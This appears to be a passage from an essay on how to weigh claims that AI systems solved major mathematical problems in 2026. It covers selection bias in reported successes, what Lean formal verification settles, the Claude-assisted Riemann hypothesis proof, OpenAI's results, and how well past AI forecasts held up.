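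Even so, three correct solutions prove that the model can sometimes solve such problems, whatever the company's motive. The value of that ability depends on the cost of checking its answers. If an attempt costs $10 and 1.5% of attempts succeed, each solution costs about $670 when a program checks the answers for free. If an expert must spend two hours on each answer, at $100 an hour, a solution costs $14,000. A rare success is therefore worth far more in mathematics, or in the search for software flaws, than in legal advice.

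Critics select too. Someone who posts a chatbot's silliest answer rarely mentions how many sensible ones came before it.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Early in 2026 Google DeepMind published a study that counted the failures. Its agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, attempted 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that Thomas Bloom's online list marked as open. AI screened the answers, and human experts judged the ones that remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that Aletheia addressed 13 problems. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four open problems solved, as DeepMind did in a later paper.

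The experts graded 200 of Aletheia's answers in full. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but most of the 63 relied on a reading of the question that Erdős can't have meant. One run therefore produced all of these percentages:

| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 technically correct answers | 200 graded answers | 31.5% |
| 13 answers to the intended problem | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
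| 13 problems addressed | 700 problems | 1.9% |
| 5 seemingly new solutions | 700 problems | 0.7% |

A company could truthfully advertise any of the 13 results. But *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix proofs with literature searches and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" on Bloom's list means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. OpenAI's mistaken Erdős announcement in 2025 came from taking "open" to mean that no solution had been published.

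DeepMind's team concluded that the problems it solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. That was a fair judgement of AI mathematics at the time, but it did not describe the rest of the year well.

OpenAI disclosed part of the same information about its Navier–Stokes effort. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company said it had tried its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and "a few other high-impact problems". Six of the seven prize problems were open, so the September announcement represents one success in six, not counting the unnamed others. The other five included the Riemann hypothesis.

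A published list of attempts can be selective. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on a fixed list of conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, so that failures would count. But the list came from an earlier project that started with 2,649 conjectures and had Gemini choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. Models will probably succeed more often on those 500 than on the other 2,149. Surveys of published claims are even harder to interpret because they contain only successes, and *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) says its table is not a definitive count of problems that AI has solved.

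### What a machine check settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In 1998, Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, with a mixture of argument and computer calculation. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a team that translated the whole proof into formal language, finishing in 2014.

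In Lean, the author writes a theorem's statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step, so readers don't have to trust the author's claim that the proof is correct. The kernel applies the same checks to every proof, including one from a model trained to score well or a company seeking headlines.

Lean's kernel does not check whether a statement is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean using its standard "natural numbers", the statement is false, because those numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

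Buzzard therefore recommends asking of any AI-written Lean proof whether the formal statement matches the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The last is a real possibility, since Lean's developers reported a bug of this kind in August 2026.

OpenAI's October release included 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the middle of the paper. A sign error led authors to retract three of the papers without Lean code. The release's README file warned of such problems, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release's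 computer science results.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, according to a summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean proof of the theorem is still valid, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

Even a correct proof can settle a narrower question than the public thinks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize, but only through a "controversial loophole".

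### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s larger than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

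The zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most √x · ln x / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. At a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate misses by only 38,263.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

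The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1970 for a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition, so if there are N points, then N · m ≤ D, and N must be small when m is large. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to m, which makes the argument hard to adapt.

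Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a toy problem, and he found the real setting that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His main example is the missing m, which Claude suggested imitating with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which would be a million links if X were a trillion.

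His timeline runs 41 days, from 6 October, when OpenAI released a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. So a milestone at one company helped lead to a bigger one at its main competitor.

No computer can check this division of labour. Alpöge may give Claude too much credit because he works for the company that sells it, or too little because he is a mathematician describing the best result of his life. His account may also be accurate.

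Other people checked the proof itself within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have chosen a convenient wording. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

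*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but he published the scripts, and others got the same result without him.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version that also passed and was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. People trust the argument much more than they understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page explanatory draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

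Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote his 940-page rival proof without AI, and one mathematician had spent months checking it the older way, by reading it. Torres reports that about eight hours after the draft became public, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

The timing of Alpöge's announcement doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic produces milestones to sell shares. He had the result on 16 November, the company went public on the 19th, and he announced the proof on the 20th, so investors who bought on the first day paid a price that didn't reflect it. However, lawyers restrict what a company can announce during a share sale, and Alpöge wrote only that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect".

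### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture is about puzzles with many unknowns, each of which can take one of k values. Every rule links two unknowns, and for each value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the rule. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, the puzzle is easy to solve. You guess a value for one unknown and follow the links to work out the rest. If you reach a contradiction, you start again with another value.

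Khot conjectured that a few conflicting rules make the puzzle extremely hard. Under his conjecture, for any small positive number ε, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some solution satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from one in which no solution satisfies more than ε. With ε = 0.01, these thresholds are 99% and 1%. NP-hard problems have no fast general algorithm unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

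The conjecture explains why progress on many practical problems had stopped where it did. One such problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If Khot is right and P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee more.

OpenAI released its proof on 6 October, with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the hundreds of proofs in the release. He quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". To learn how strong one of its central components was, she had to ask OpenAI's model, which assembled the answer from passages throughout the paper.

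The news had leaked nearly a month before. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September friends began texting Dor Minzer, a leading expert at MIT, that OpenAI might have a proof and he should publish anything he had. He and two colleagues rushed out a milestone result of their own. People were evidently making progress on related questions too, which fits Merton's view that discoveries come when a field is ready.

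### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof in Lean shows that a system reached the result once. The file is the same whether the model found the proof on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth, and whether it cost $2,000 or $20 million. Anyone who wants to know how often the system succeeds, or how much it costs, has to rely on the company's account or run a test like DeepMind's.

A result also doesn't show how much help the model had. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis result is more famous, but the single-prompt results may be better evidence of what a model can do without expert help.

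A company can choose which obscure problem to publicize after solving it, but it can't make a problem famous in retrospect. Fame therefore limits selection, but some remains because any of several famous problems could be the one solved. If each of 20 famous problems has a 5% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance that at least one is solved is 64%, and that one will make the news. This objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it the one result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI.

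A test named in advance can still be the wrong one. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue succeeded at chess without reaching that core. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) raises the possibility that models might likewise solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

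Yudkowsky's claim is narrower and more plausible. He thinks the methods should work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. The October release gives this claim some support. METR had found little improvement in algorithm records by August, but Aaronson lists a proof from October that lowers the matrix-multiplication exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. That drop is about fifty times as large as all the earlier improvements since 2010 combined.

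That still doesn't make training cheaper. The methods that are fastest in theory usually save time only on tables far bigger than any computer could store. Another October paper breaks a famous barrier for multiplying whole numbers, but for numbers with a trillion digits, the formula implies a saving of less than a billionth of one percent, which an engineer would never notice. The theorem matters to mathematicians because the barrier had stood for decades.

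### Forecasts made in advance

Forecasts are useful evidence because nobody can adjust them to fit the results. They are also the natural way to test Vinge's version of the singularity.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | November 2026 |
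| Metaculus, a week before the proof | Riemann hypothesis solved in 2035 | November 2026 |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | About a working week by November |
| Ajeya Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of the year | About a working week by November |
| Newell and Simon, 1958 | Computer chess champion within ten years | 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work within twenty years | Had not happened by 1980 |
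| Elon Musk | General AI by 2025, later by 2026 | First date missed |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction, mostly on politics and economics. An event they give a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so a single surprise proves little. AI experts in the same 2022 tournament gave 8.6%, which was better but also low. Bad luck is a poor explanation for a second miss. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 2.3% × 10%, or about one in 430. But they are related, because both forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which is presumably what the superforecasters got wrong.

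Almost everyone's forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. When someone asked Claude itself how likely a proof was within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05%. Mowshowitz adds that this estimate did not account for why anyone would be asking.

A week after the proof, traders put the chance of P versus NP being settled before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% the week before. Mowshowitz thinks they overreacted. Forecasts that jump tenfold in a week look like what Vinge had in mind, but these all concern one field.

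Forecasts of the time horizon have held up better. In January Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, after a new model did unexpectedly well in February, she raised her forecast to over 100. METR's November figure of about a working week is close to the upper end of her January range and well below her March forecast. The January forecast was off by less than one doubling and the March forecast by more than one, so the earlier one may have been more accurate, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

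Believers in fast progress most often mention Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and Dan Williams says in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that it has held up surprisingly well. When the story was wrong, it sometimes predicted progress too late. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was beating most human players by late 2022.

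But we remember Kokotajlo's story because it came true. If 200 people had written such stories, each with a 1% chance of seeming prophetic by luck, we should expect two to seem so. Luck is less likely to explain a story with many separate details, and he wrote this one before ChatGPT existed. His later forecast, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because people were already watching when it came out in 2025. The abilities it projected have far exceeded what agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google, though the two measures aren't quite the same.

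Failed predictions are also remembered selectively. Simon's twenty-year prediction became famous because it was so wrong and he was so eminent, but a less selective collection gives a similar picture. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts agreed on a date no more than non-experts did. In 1965, I. J. Good himself thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

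The accuracy of predictions about AI has depended on what people were predicting. Since about 2020, those who expected fast progress on specific, measurable tasks have done better than their critics and professional forecasters. In more than sixty years, nobody who gave an early date for general AI has been right so far. The superforecasters were too cautious, and their record is the most informative because the organisers chose them before anyone knew the answers.

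### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams, a self-described sceptic, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond people at nearly everything, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams argues that the best objections challenge only the speed and scale of these changes. Self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual than enthusiasts expect, but he thinks they are right about the direction.

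This accurately describes the sceptics who have predicted well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models will keep improving but dispute how fast offices and hospitals will change. Sceptics who doubted that models would keep improving have done worse. Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Williams gets this result partly by choosing which objections count as the best, since Riemer and Peter would deny that AI and people are on a common scale.

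It is also easy to predict the direction of progress correctly and get the dates wrong. In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem. On a generous reading, that happened in 1996, when a program settled an open question in algebra. On a strict reading, it took until 2026. Their predictions about chess and theorems both came true, but took about four to seven times as long as they expected.

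A claim about the direction of AI progress deserves credit only if it could have turned out false, and this one still could. If the best models were still only borderline at designing evaluations in 2030, after several more generations, the claim would be in doubt for work that needs judgement.

With this distinction, Williams concedes less to the singularity than it seems, because the singularity is a claim about speed. In the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI keeps improving even when its progress slows. A sceptic can therefore grant everything else and still refute the singularity by winning the argument about speed.

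His practical conclusion is stronger. He knows of no decisive objection, so sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts may be right. Suppose a sceptic began 2026 thinking there was a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next few years, and thinks the year's events were ten times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic's estimate should rise to about 9%. The sceptic can still say an explosion probably won't happen, but most people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

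The response to a 9% chance again depends on speed. A country with fifteen years can test new rules and replace the ones that fail, while a country with two years has to use existing institutions.
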